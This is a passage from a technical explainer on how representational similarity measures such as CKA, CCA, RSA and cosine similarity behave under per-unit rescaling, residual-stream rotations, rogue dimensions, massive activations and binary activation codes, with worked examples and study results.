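Multiplying a whole layer by s multiplies the Euclidean distance between any two activation vectors by s but does not change their cosine similarity. Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the vectors' coordinates. Cosine similarity is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so s cancels. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

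When each unit is rescaled by its own factor, the factors do not cancel in either measure. The table compares x1 with the other inputs in the two-unit network, before and after we divide b by 20 and multiply its outgoing weight by 20.

| x1 compared with | Cosine, original | Cosine, b ÷ 20 | Distance, original | Distance, b ÷ 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2 | 0.100 | 0.894 | 10.05 | 1.12 |
| x3 | 0.995 | 0.447 | 10.05 | 1.12 |
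| x4 | 0.904 | 0.928 | 5.39 | 2.02 |

The nearest neighbour of x1 by cosine similarity is x3 in the original network and x4 in the rescaled one, where x3 is the least similar of the three. The nearest of the three by distance is x4 before rescaling, but x4 is the farthest afterwards. Both networks give the same outputs, so the function alone does not determine which input is most like x1.

The raw distance between two inputs' activations is arbitrary, even if every unit in the layer is rescaled by the same factor. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, points out that a compensated rescaling of a whole ReLU layer can give this distance any positive value without changing the outputs. A common factor doesn't change the ratios of distances within the layer, but different factors for different units can.

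### Comparing two layers

Two layers may have different numbers of units, and unit 5 of one need not correspond to unit 5 of the other, so the usual measures avoid matching units one to one. Let X and Y be the activation tables of two layers for the same inputs, with each unit's mean subtracted.

- **Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** computes the distance between every pair of inputs in X, does the same in Y, and correlates the two lists of distances, often by rank.
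- **Linear CKA** computes the dot product of every pair of inputs in each layer. This gives two tables, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, and the score is the cosine between them when each table is read as one long vector: Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²).
- **Procrustes distance** rotates Y to fit X as closely as possible and takes the square root of the remaining sum of squared differences. Bures similarity is a related score that ignores the overall size of each layer.
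- **Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** looks for a weighted sum of the units in X and another of the units in Y that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations.

The next table shows which changes to a layer leave each measure the same. "Rotation" includes reflections and reorderings of the units. For measures that compare two layers, the change applies to only one layer. The invariance classes for these measures come from Armenta, who draws on Kornblith and colleagues' 2019 paper on CKA and the catalogue in Klabunde and colleagues' ReSi benchmark. The entries for distance, cosine and the last row follow from the formulas.

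| Measure | Common scaling | Per-unit scaling | Rotation | Any invertible linear map | Two-unit example, b ÷ 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | no | no | yes | no | x1 to x3: 10.05 → 1.12 |
| Cosine similarity | yes | no | yes | no | x1 to x3: 0.995 → 0.447 |
| RSA with rank correlation | yes | no | yes | no | 0.76 |
| Linear CKA | yes | no | yes | no | 0.75 |
| Procrustes distance | no | no | yes | no | 12.97 |
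| Bures similarity | yes | no | yes | no | 0.87 |
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| Linear CKA after dividing each unit by its standard deviation | yes | yes | no | no | 1 |

In the rows from RSA down, the last column compares the original layer with its rescaled copy. Two identical layers would have a Procrustes distance of 0 and score 1 on the other measures in these rows.

### Why CKA changes under per-unit scaling

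The table K is a sum with one term per unit. If h_j is the column of unit j's activations over all the inputs, then

K = Σ_j h_j h_jᵀ.

In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) use this decomposition to analyze how rescaling affects a layer. Multiplying every unit by s multiplies K by s², which cancels in CKA because K appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If each unit has its own factor s_j, each unit's term in K is multiplied by s_j². This changes the terms' relative weights, which dividing K by a single number can't restore.

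In the two-unit network, b accounts for 97.8% of the layer's total variance before rescaling and 9.9% after, so CKA compares a table that mostly reflects b with one that mostly reflects a. The score is still 0.75 because a and b have a correlation of −0.83 over the four inputs, and CKA ignores the sign of that correlation. If a and b kept these variances but were uncorrelated, the same rescaling would lower CKA to 0.13.

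### The size of the effect in image classifiers

Armenta measured the effect in three pretrained image classifiers, ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet. He rescaled each hidden unit by a random factor between 0 and 2, adjusted the later weights to compensate, and compared the last hidden layer before and after on 25,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives averages over 50 random rescalings of each network. The CKA scores are corrected for small-sample bias.

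| Measure | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.908 | 0.902 | 0.935 |
| Bures similarity | 0.920 | 0.925 | 0.956 |
| RSA | 0.841 | 0.908 | 0.958 |

The Procrustes distance was between 23% and 30% of its maximum. None of the six distinct measures that Armenta applied to the hidden layer gave the value for an exact match. Armenta notes that CCA, which was not among the six, would have given that value.

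The rescaled copies still had much higher CKA with the originals than different networks had with each other. Two different architectures scored between 0.36 and 0.54, and a trained network compared with an untrained one scored at most 0.06. But rescaling of this strength makes a CKA of 0.91 hard to interpret, because the missing 0.09 could come from a real difference between two networks or from a harmless choice of scale.

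The size of the drop depends on the factors and the layer. Factors between 0 and 2 are severe because they shrink some units' activations almost to zero, and these factors vary far more than the ones that balanced Kim's public checkpoints. Armenta expects the change to shrink towards zero as the factors approach 1. In a layer of uncorrelated units with equal variances, factors between 0 and 2 would reduce CKA to about 0.75. The measured scores are higher, probably because many units in a trained layer carry overlapping signals, so the random factors partly average out.

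Armenta instead compares networks by a table computed from each network's function. The table has a row for each class and a column for each input coordinate. Each entry is the gradient of the class score with respect to that coordinate, multiplied by the coordinate's value. A final column contains the effect of the biases, and each row sums to the score of its class. In a ReLU network, rescaling leaves this table unchanged at almost every input, and networks with different architectures have tables of the same shape. However, when Armenta tested both the table and the ordinary hidden activations for detecting images altered to fool a small classifier, the activations worked better with five of six detectors.

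### How far the geometry can move

Theiss and colleagues study how much the similarity table K can vary while the network's function stays fixed. Their theory covers networks with one hidden layer. For ReLU units, compensated rescaling can give the terms of K any positive weights. Two other changes also alter K without affecting the output. Replacing a unit with two copies, each with half the outgoing weight, doubles the unit's term, and adding a unit whose outgoing weights are zero adds a new term.

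With any activation function, units can be duplicated without changing the network's function. Duplication can therefore change the CKA score of a GELU layer, even though its units cannot be rescaled without changing the function. Duplication does not affect CCA, because a second copy of a unit adds no new weighted sums of the activations.

Such changes can be larger in wider networks. Theiss and colleagues correlate K with a fixed reference table, such as one from brain recordings of the same stimuli. They prove that the range of possible correlations grows with width until it reaches limits that do not depend on the function the network computes. If the inputs are affinely independent, which is typical when the number of inputs is at most one more than the number of input dimensions, the correlation can come arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 for any reference table. For P inputs, P(P − 1)/2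 − 1 units beyond the minimum width are enough, which is 5 extra units for 4 inputs and 4,949 for 100.

A small experiment by Theiss and colleagues illustrates the construction. They trained 1,000 ReLU networks with two hidden units on XOR, the task of telling whether two binary inputs differ. The 296 successful runs formed six types of solution in two families, and similarity tables from different families were nearly uncorrelated. They then took one solution, added a unit from the other family with an outgoing weight of zero, duplicated that unit and scaled up both copies. The network still computed the same function, but its similarity table now closely resembled that of the other family.

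These networks could exist, but training need not produce them. Theiss and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, all the equivalent networks with the smallest sum of squared weights have the same similarity table, whatever their width. In that table, each unit's activations count according to how much the unit contributes to the function. Weight decay pushes training toward this minimum, although nobody has shown that large trained models reach it.

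The result suggests applying Kim's balancing remedy to the incoming and outgoing norms of each ReLU unit before computing CKA. This would remove the effect of rescaling. It would also cancel the effect of splitting a unit into copies, because each copy has smaller outgoing weights and so would have smaller activations after balancing.

### What CCA gives up

Units do not need to be balanced before CCA, which finds the weighted sums of two layers' units that correlate most strongly. An invertible linear map of a layer's units, such as rescaling, does not change the set of possible weighted sums, so the strongest correlations stay the same. If b is divided by 20, for example, multiplying its weight by 20 gives the same sum.

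CCA can fail to distinguish layers when there are too few inputs. With n inputs, a unit's centred activations form a vector in a space of n − 1 dimensions. Once a layer has n − 1 linearly independent units, weighted sums of them can produce every vector in that space. If both layers have that many, every correlation CCA finds is perfect and the score is 1, whatever the layers have learned. With four inputs, three independent units per layer are enough. Even two unrelated layers of two units each have at least one perfect correlation, because two planes through the origin in three-dimensional space always share a line.

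The problem grows gradually as the number of images, n, falls toward the number of units in each layer, p. For two unrelated layers, the average squared correlation is about p/(n − 1) by chance. With 2,048 units, as in the last hidden layer of ResNet-152, that is 0.08 for the 25,000 images in Armenta's main experiment. For the 2,048 images in Armenta's control comparisons, it would be 1 unless some units were redundant, and CCA could not have distinguished a trained network from an untrained one.

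If two layers each have at least as many linearly independent units as there are inputs, some invertible linear map turns one layer's activations on those inputs into the other's. Any measure that is unchanged by all such maps must therefore treat the layers as identical. Armenta reports that Kornblith and colleagues set CCA aside because of this invariance.

One common compromise, SVCCA, reduces each layer to its directions of highest variance and then applies CCA. This leaves fewer dimensions in which to find chance correlations, but the variances depend on the units' scales. If we keep one direction per layer in the two-unit example, that direction is mostly b before rescaling and mostly a afterwards, and the score falls from 1 to 0.86.

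CCA is also unchanged by invertible linear maps that mix units, which is more invariance than the symmetry of a ReLU layer requires. Dividing each unit by its standard deviation before computing CKA matches that symmetry more closely, because it removes the per-unit factors without making the result invariant to every mixture of units. But it gives a nearly constant unit the same weight as a highly variable one, which may amplify noise.

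### The place of measurement

Per-unit factors can affect a comparison only if one records the activations after the rescaling and before it is compensated. In the two-unit network, the factors change a and b but not the sum 2a + 0.1b that the next layer receives.

*Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (Lin, Herbst and Jegelka, 2026) relies on this distinction. Its system, PARIS, uses only the weights of two networks to predict how similar two of their layers would be under measures such as CKA, without running either network. In one test on 50 ResNets, the predictions of PARIS's two versions had correlations of 0.61 and 0.64 with measured linear CKA. Lin and colleagues do not make PARIS invariant to every rescaling that preserves a network's output, because a factor that later layers undo can still change the similarity score PARIS predicts.

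If both the factor and its compensation come before the chosen layer, the true score doesn't change, and a good prediction shouldn't either. To test this, Lin and colleagues rescaled channels inside the blocks of ResNets so that the factors cancelled before each block's output. The correlations between predicted and true scores remained "relatively stable". This is weaker than invariance, since individual predictions can change while the correlation barely does, and they say that their design does not guarantee invariance.

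For attention, PARIS uses the product of the query and key weights instead of the separate matrices, and does the same for the value and output weights. Any invertible change of basis inside the head cancels exactly in these products.

The choice of measure should therefore follow from the place where one records the activations:

| Activations | Changes that preserve the function | Comparisons that stay the same |
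|---|---|---|
| Hidden ReLU or SwiGLU units | a factor for each unit; reordering | CCA; CKA after dividing each unit by its standard deviation |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | rotation; common scaling, almost exactly | cosine, RSA, CKA, Bures similarity, CCA |
| Queries or keys of one attention head, without rotary embeddings | any invertible linear map | CCA |

### Rotations of the residual stream

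RMSNorm's divisor depends only on a vector's length, which rotation preserves. Engineers can therefore rotate a transformer's residual stream and absorb the rotation into the weights that write to it and read from it, after moving the normalisation layers' learned gains into the neighbouring weights. The quantisation methods QuaRot and SpinQuant apply such rotations to real models. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, so in models that use it, this works only for rotations that leave the all-ones direction fixed.

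Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, used them to test parallel analysis, a method for deciding how many directions of variation in a dataset are meaningful. The method computes the variances along the data's principal directions, then shuffles each coordinate separately across the data points and computes the variances again. Shuffling keeps each coordinate's values but destroys its correlations with the others. The method keeps the leading directions whose original variance exceeds the corresponding variance after shuffling.

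Rotating the axes leaves the principal variances of the original data unchanged but changes those of the shuffled data. Shuffling preserves each coordinate's variance, which depends on the axes, and makes the correlations between coordinates zero on average. In the two-unit data, the largest principal variance is 55.6. Coordinates a and b have variances of 1.25 and 54.7, so 55.6 barely exceeds the shuffled reference of 54.7. If we rotate the axes so that both coordinates have a variance of 28.0, 55.6 is about twice the reference. If we align one axis with the leading direction, that coordinate has a variance of 55.6, so the largest principal variance equals the reference.

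Karasan tested how this affects a scorer used to detect whether a text contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The scorer uses parallel analysis to select the main directions in a language model's activations on the text, then measures how much of the answer's activations lies along them. Karasan used five models with between 0.5 and 1.7 billion parameters and three question-answering datasets. Each combination of model and dataset had 50 questions, each paired with one text that contained the evidence and one that did not. Karasan applied five rotations to each model, giving 25 rotations and, across the three datasets, 75 comparisons. On the ten prompts checked, the rotated models produced the same output tokens as the originals.

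In the median comparison, the number of selected directions changed for 79% of the texts. Most changes were small, with a median of 2 directions out of about 39. Even so, the scorer's yes-or-no decision changed for 26% of the texts in the median comparison.

The randomness of the shuffling does not explain this. When Karasan repeated the analysis on unrotated activations with a new random seed, the number of directions changed for only 74 of 1,200 texts, and no decision changed. In another control, Karasan only centred the activations, so rotation left the principal variances exactly the same. The number of directions still changed for 1,141 of 1,200 texts, so in this control the changes must come from the shuffled reference.

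All these transformations are rotations, and none of them rescales a unit, so they aren't evidence of how often scale misleads researchers. They do show that scale invariance is not enough, because a scale-invariant measure can still change under rotation. Karasan's full scorer first divides every coordinate by its standard deviation, so a positive factor on any one coordinate would cancel, yet its decisions changed under rotation. CKA with standardised units, in the last row of the invariance table, has the same weakness. If we rotate the two-unit data by 45 degrees, it falls from 1 to 0.92, while ordinary CKA stays at 1.

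Karasan also proves that no reference made only from the data can avoid the problem while keeping the values of every coordinate. If such a reference also rotated with the data, it would have to keep the values along every axis. Together these values determine the whole set of data points, so the reference could only be the original data in a different order, with all the correlations still in place.

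Two alternative scores omitted the shuffling and used only dot products between activation vectors. Rotation preserves these dot products, so the scores changed by less than one part in ten million. They separated texts with evidence from texts without it about as well as parallel analysis did, with median AUROCs of 0.697 and 0.712 compared with 0.703. AUROC is the probability that a text with the evidence scores higher than one without it, so all three were only moderately accurate. The model's own log-probability for the answer, which needs no access to internal activations, reached 0.689.

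## What happens when a few units or tokens are far larger than the rest?

Training can produce very uneven scales even when no one deliberately rescales or rotates the network. In a language model's activation table, each row belongs to one token (a word or piece of a word) and each column to one unit. A large unit is a column whose values are far bigger than those in other columns for most tokens. A large token is a row that is far longer, as a vector, than the other rows. Either can determine the result of a comparison, and a remedy for large units often fails for large tokens.

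### How one unit can decide a similarity

The cosine similarity of two activation vectors u and v is a sum with one term per unit:

cos(u, v) = Σ_i u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

If one unit's values are 50 times as large as the others', its terms are 2,500 times as large. Take three tokens in a layer of four units:

| Token | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 50 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
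| q | −50 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| r | 50 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Unit 1 is so much larger than the other three units that it almost entirely determines the cosine similarity between tokens. Tokens p and q have the same values in units 2, 3 and 4, but their similarity is −0.998. Tokens p and r have opposite values in those units, but their similarity is 0.998. Without unit 1, the similarities would be 1 and −1, respectively. Unit 1 also accounts for 99.9% of the layer's total variance, which is the sum of the units' variances.

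A large mean in one unit makes the similarities between tokens nearly equal, while a large variance can change their order. If unit 1 were 50 for all three tokens, for example, p and q would have a similarity of 1, and p and r would have a similarity of 0.998. The small differences would still come from the other units, so the order of the pairs would be right.

### Rogue dimensions

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) applied this decomposition to four language models with 768 units per layer. They ran the models on 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, sampled 500,000 pairs of tokens, and averaged each unit's term over the pairs. They called the few units that dominated the sum "rogue dimensions." They then removed the top unit, recomputed all the similarities, and squared the correlation between the old and new values. A result near 1 means the remaining units give nearly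 the same similarities as the whole layer.

| Model and layer | Mean cosine of random pairs | Share from the top unit | Squared correlation after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 |
| Word2Vec (an older model with one fixed vector per word) | 0.130 | 3.1% | 0.998 |

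If all 768 units contributed equally, each would supply 0.13% of the total. In GPT-2, removing the top three units lowered the squared correlation to 0.232. In BERT and XLNet, a single unit largely determined which tokens looked similar.

These models are old and small, but some newer ones have the same problem. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, examined 19 text encoders with up to seven billion parameters. In nine of them, a single unit accounted for more than 1% of the variance. Most of these nine were ordinary language models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, while most models trained to compare texts fell below 1%. GPT-2 had the highest share, with 41% of its variance in one unit.

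For the nine uneven encoders, the rank correlation between cosine similarity and the correct labels averaged 0.324. Removing the ten principal directions with the highest variance raised it to 0.417, but removing ten random directions had little effect. In the other ten encoders, removing the top directions lowered the correlation by 0.014 because those directions carried useful information.

### Massive activations

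A single activation can also be far larger than the rest. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call an activation massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median size in its layer. They looked at the residual stream, whose coordinates count as units here. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation was 2,622 and the median size was 0.2. The massive activations appeared in only two units, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

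Massive activations and units that are large for many tokens are separate phenomena, even within one model. Using an existing definition of such units, Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them had massive activations.

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced these huge values to one or two early blocks, which add them to the residual stream. The values stay there until late blocks add values of the opposite sign. Sun and colleagues also placed every vocabulary item of seven Llama and Qwen models in the first position. In each model, at least 98.4% of the items developed massive activations there, so the size of the activations gives almost no information about which token is in that position.

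In the Llama and Qwen models, these very large activations come mainly from the SwiGLU layer, which multiplies two projections of its input. When the input points in a particular direction, both projections are large, and their product grows with the square of the input's alignment with that direction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the trigger to a single input channel of this layer. The channel's position is fixed for each model.

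### A few large inputs in CKA

One large input can make two unrelated layers look identical to CKA, the similarity score introduced in the previous section. Suppose each layer has one unit, in which case CKA is the squared correlation between the units:

| Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | −2 |

Over inputs 2 to 4, the units are uncorrelated and CKA is 0. Including input 1 raises CKA to 0.999. CCA is invariant to per-unit scaling but gives almost the same score, because the difference in size is between inputs (rows).

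*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) found this effect in large image classifiers. Earlier work had compared every pair of layers within a network and found long blocks of consecutive layers with CKA scores near 1. Nguyen and colleagues traced these blocks to a small group of images whose activation vectors were far longer than the rest and pointed in similar directions. These images had blue backgrounds in one ResNet-164 and white backgrounds in a copy trained from a different random start. Plain blue images activated the first network even more strongly.

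When Nguyen and colleagues left out the 10% most dominant images, the blocks of high CKA scores disappeared in all three training runs they examined. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough. The high scores therefore came from how these layers represented a small share of the images. Basing CKA on cosine similarities weakened the blocks but did not remove them, because giving every vector the same length does not change the direction that the dominant images share. The experiments used large networks trained on small image datasets, so they do not establish how common such blocks are elsewhere.

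### Entropy and compression valleys

Large tokens also affect measures of how many directions a layer uses. Matrix-based entropy splits the sum of squares of an activation table among perpendicular directions. If direction j has the share p_j, the entropy is

H = −Σ_j p_j log p_j.

The entropy of the directions' shares of total squared length is high when many directions have similar shares and near zero when one direction has almost everything. For 100 perpendicular token vectors of length 1, the entropy is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. If we make the first vector 100 times as long, its direction gets 99% of the total and the entropy falls to 0.14 bits. The other 99 vectors are unchanged, and their entropy without the long one is 6.63 bits.

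In many language models this entropy drops sharply in the middle layers, a pattern known as a compression valley. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, connect it to massive activations. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of the others. They prove that the largest share satisfies

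p₁ ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R),

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other tokens align with the first. If M is much larger than R, the share must be close to 1 and the entropy close to zero, whatever the other tokens represent.

From layer to layer in six models, changes in the length of the first token's activation vector correlated at about −0.9 with changes in entropy. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues then stopped the feedforward part of LLaMA3 8B's first layer from adding anything to the first token. The normalised entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. The attention sinks, heads that direct much of their attention to an uninformative token such as the first, also disappeared.

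This is good evidence that massive activations cause the measured valley. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also argue that the middle layers compress information, which would explain why simple classifiers trained on activations often work best there. The drop in entropy doesn't establish compression, because one token with a very large norm can cause the whole drop while the other tokens' activations remain spread over as many directions as before. Testing for compression would require recomputing the entropy without that token.

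*Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (2025) at first included the tokens that mark the start or end of a protein sequence, which had unusually long vectors. Removing these tokens raised the estimated number of dimensions in use, but the pattern of expansion and contraction across layers remained, so the large tokens had not created that pattern in these models.

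The choice of tokens may also explain an apparent conflict about LLaMA3 8B. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that activations in this model reached at most 30 to 40, and that it took hundreds of principal directions to cover most of the variance. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, where activations reached about 8,000, one or two directions covered 50% to 90% of the variance. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, however, found very large first-token vectors in LLaMA3 8B, so the two analyses probably sampled different tokens.

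### Standardising each unit

The simplest remedy for large units is to subtract each unit's mean μ over some reference data and divide by its standard deviation σ. This removes per-unit scaling exactly. If a unit's activations are s times as large, so are its mean and standard deviation, and

(sh − sμ) / (sσ) = (h − μ) / σ.

In the two-unit network of the earlier sections, unit b is 10 on input x1 and has a mean of 8.75 and a standard deviation of 7.40, so its standardised value on x1 is 0.17. Dividing b's activations by 20 changes the first three numbers to 0.5, 0.4375 and 0.37 but leaves the standardised value at 0.17.

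Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether standardising helps by comparing the models' word similarities with human ratings from four datasets. It improved the agreement in nearly every layer of every model, except the early layers of BERT, and worked better overall than removing top directions or replacing activations with ranks. Subtracting the mean alone did not help in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue units also had very high variance.

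Rotating the residual stream changes the result of standardising, as the previous section showed, but the way models are trained gives some reason to use the individual units as the axes. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes the alignment of outliers with single coordinates to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales each parameter's update separately.

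**Nearly silent units.** Standardising gives every unit a variance of 1, even if its original variance was only noise, so a negligible activation can come to dominate a vector. Suppose a unit outputs 0 on 9,999 inputs and 0.001 on one. Its standardised value on that one input is 100, which adds 10,000 to the vector's squared length. In a layer of 768 units, the other 767 typically add about 767 in total, so this unit accounts for 93% of the squared length.

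One cannot discard such units, because their outgoing weights may be large. If a unit never varies in the reference data, σ is zero and the formula fails. Adding a small constant to σ fixes this but makes the result slightly dependent on scale again, as with the selectivity index.

The mean and standard deviation depend on the reference data, which are the inputs used to compute them. When we standardise the two-unit example using all four inputs, x1 and x4 have a cosine similarity of −1.00. If we leave x2 out of the reference data, the similarity is −0.11, although x1, x4 and the network are the same. With thousands of inputs, leaving one out matters much less, but switching from encyclopaedia text to computer code could still change many units' statistics. Two studies that standardise on different data may therefore report different similarities for the same pair of inputs.

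Standardising each unit does not always remove the effect of a large token or other input. In the CKA example with one large input, standardising both units leaves the score at 0.999, because correlations do not depend on the units' scale. In a wider layer, an input that is large by the same ratio in every unit keeps its share of the variance, because standardising divides all the units by about the same factor. Nguyen and colleagues' ResNets already standardised each channel through batch normalisation, and dominant images still arose. Residual connections can carry large values past the batch normalisation layers.

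When a token is large in only two units, standardising each unit stops that token from dominating the variance, but it also nearly erases what those units encode about the other tokens. Consider 4,096 tokens with 4,096 units, where ordinary activations have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the first token has the values 2,557 and −1,507 in two units, the averages for LLaMA2-7B. Before standardising, this token has about 68% of the total variance. Afterwards, each of its two large values has a size of about 64, and its share is below 0.1%. But the first of these units had a standard deviation of about 40, almost entirely because of that one token, so standardising shrinks an ordinary difference of 0.5 between two other tokens to 0.0125.

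Leaving out the first token before computing the statistics avoids this problem, but doesn't correct for units that are large for the remaining tokens. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, Timkey and van Schijndel found a mean cosine similarity above 0.99 between tokens in the first position, and it was still 0.623 between tokens in other positions. An analysis therefore has to check both tokens and units for unusually large values.

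### Do the large values do any work?

The effect of removing large units varies between studies. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual units to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the units that dominated cosine similarity had almost no effect. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022), by contrast, describes BERT-type models as highly sensitive to the removal of outlier units. In more recent language models, *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that last-layer outlier units strongly affected predictions and favoured common words such as "the" and "and". Removing a similar number of random units never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. The studies use different models and define outliers differently, but they show that large units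 are neither always useless nor always essential.

The replacement value matters more for massive activations than for the ordinary units in the section on ablation. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, its mean accuracy on five tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting four activations of median size to zero had no effect. When they instead replaced the massive activations with their averages over other texts, accuracy was 68.94%, so it depended on these values being large but hardly on how they varied with the input.

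*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on more models. The table shows some of its results as perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
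| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Setting the very large activations to zero ruined some models and barely affected others, and Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would be affected. Replacing these activations with their mean was harmless in every model in the table. A researcher can therefore usually ignore them when studying what a layer represents about a particular text, but not when studying what keeps the model working.

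The large values have their effect partly through normalisation. In the LLaMA2-7B example, RMSNorm (with its gains at 1) turns the first token's two large values into about 55 and −32, and shrinks its ordinary values from 0.5 to about 0.01. This removes almost everything specific to the token, so later layers receive nearly the same vector whatever the first word is. Sun, Canziani and colleagues show that attention heads use this stable vector as a sink. If the two large values are set to zero, RMSNorm scales the other values to a size of about 1, and the heads receive an unfamiliar vector.

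A model can do without massive activations if it learns that way from the start. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with seven billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and varied the normalisation:

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Heads with an attention sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each block (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
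| An S-shaped function applied to each unit separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The models predicted text about equally well, and the sinks remained even when the largest activation was 25 times smaller. With standard normalisation but no weight decay, the largest activation grew to 12,275 and perplexity was slightly worse, at 10.4. The size of these activations is therefore a poor guide to how well a model works, though a model that has learned to use them may fail without them.

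Nguyen and colleagues found a similar result for dominant images. They added a training penalty that applied whenever one principal direction held more than 20% of a layer's variance. The penalty removed the blocks of near-identical layers without reducing accuracy.

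## How does an on-or-off code remove the dependence on scale?

Standardising corrects the size of an activation but keeps it. A binary code drops the size and keeps one bit per unit, which is 1 if the activation is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The codes in this section come from networks with ordinary activations, which a researcher converts to bits after training. (Networks that learn with on-or-off features from the start come later.)

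With a threshold at zero, the three tokens p, q and r from the previous section have the codes 1101, 0101 and 1010. The codes of p and q differ only in the bit for unit 1, the very large unit, while those of p and r differ in the other three bits. Cosine similarity rated p as closer to r than to q because unit 1 outweighed the rest, but in the code every unit counts for one bit.

### Three thresholds

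Whether a code depends on a unit's scale is decided by the threshold. Let h(x) be a unit's activation on input x.

With a threshold at zero, a unit's bit is 1 if h(x) > 0 and 0 otherwise. If s is positive, sh(x) > 0 exactly when h(x) > 0, so the code is invariant to per-unit scaling. Compensated rescaling multiplies each ReLU unit's activation by a positive factor, so it leaves the code of the whole network unchanged. The code also stays the same if the factor differs from input to input, so a token with an unusually long vector has no more influence than any other.

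An on-or-off code can set its threshold at a quantile of the unit's own activations. The bit is 1 if h(x) > T, where T is chosen so that a fixed share of the unit's activations, such as the top 0.5%, lie above it. This code stays the same when any increasing function f is applied to all of a unit's activations. Because f preserves their order, the same activations are in the top 0.5%, and the new threshold is f(T). Since f(h(x)) > f(T) exactly when h(x) > T, no bit changes.

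With **a fixed threshold other than zero**, the bit is 1 if h(x) > t for a constant t, such as 6. After rescaling by s, the condition becomes sh(x) > t, or h(x) > t/s, which is a different threshold on the original activations. The code is therefore not invariant even to common scaling.

In the two-unit network, a threshold at zero gives the inputs x1 to x4 the codes 11, 10, 01 and 11, both before and after we divide b by 20. The next table shows b's bits on the four inputs for this threshold and for one at the unit's mean. The mean scales with the unit, so rescaling b doesn't change the bits from the mean threshold, but other increasing transformations can.

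| Threshold for b | Original | b ÷ 20 | b squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1011 | 1011 | 1011 |
| Median | 1010 | 1010 | 1010 |
| Mean | 1010 | 1010 | 0010 |
| Fixed at 6 | 1010 | 0000 | 1011 |

With a threshold at zero, squaring the activations does not change the code, because zero stays zero and positive numbers stay positive. Adding 1 to every activation, however, would turn every bit on.

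The proof for quantiles assumes that T is one of the unit's observed activations. Software often places a quantile between two observed activations, and then the invariance can fail for new inputs. For example, the median of b is 7.5, halfway between 5 and 10, but the median of b squared is 62.5, while the square of 7.5 is 56.25. A new input with b = 7.7 therefore counts as on before squaring and off after.

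### ReLU codes and linear regions

In a ReLU network, the zero-threshold code has a geometric meaning. An active unit passes on its weighted sum unchanged and an inactive one passes on zero. If D is the diagonal matrix with the code's bits on its diagonal, then

ReLU(Wx + β) = D(Wx + β).

Inputs with the same code have the same D, so the layer applies the same linear map plus a constant to all of them. By the same argument at each layer, inputs with the same code across all hidden layers share a single such map from input to output. The set of inputs with one code is a linear region. Shepeleva, Zellinger and colleagues (2020) prove in *ReLU Code Space* that codes and regions correspond one to one and that each region is a polyhedron, a shape with flat faces, up to its boundary points.

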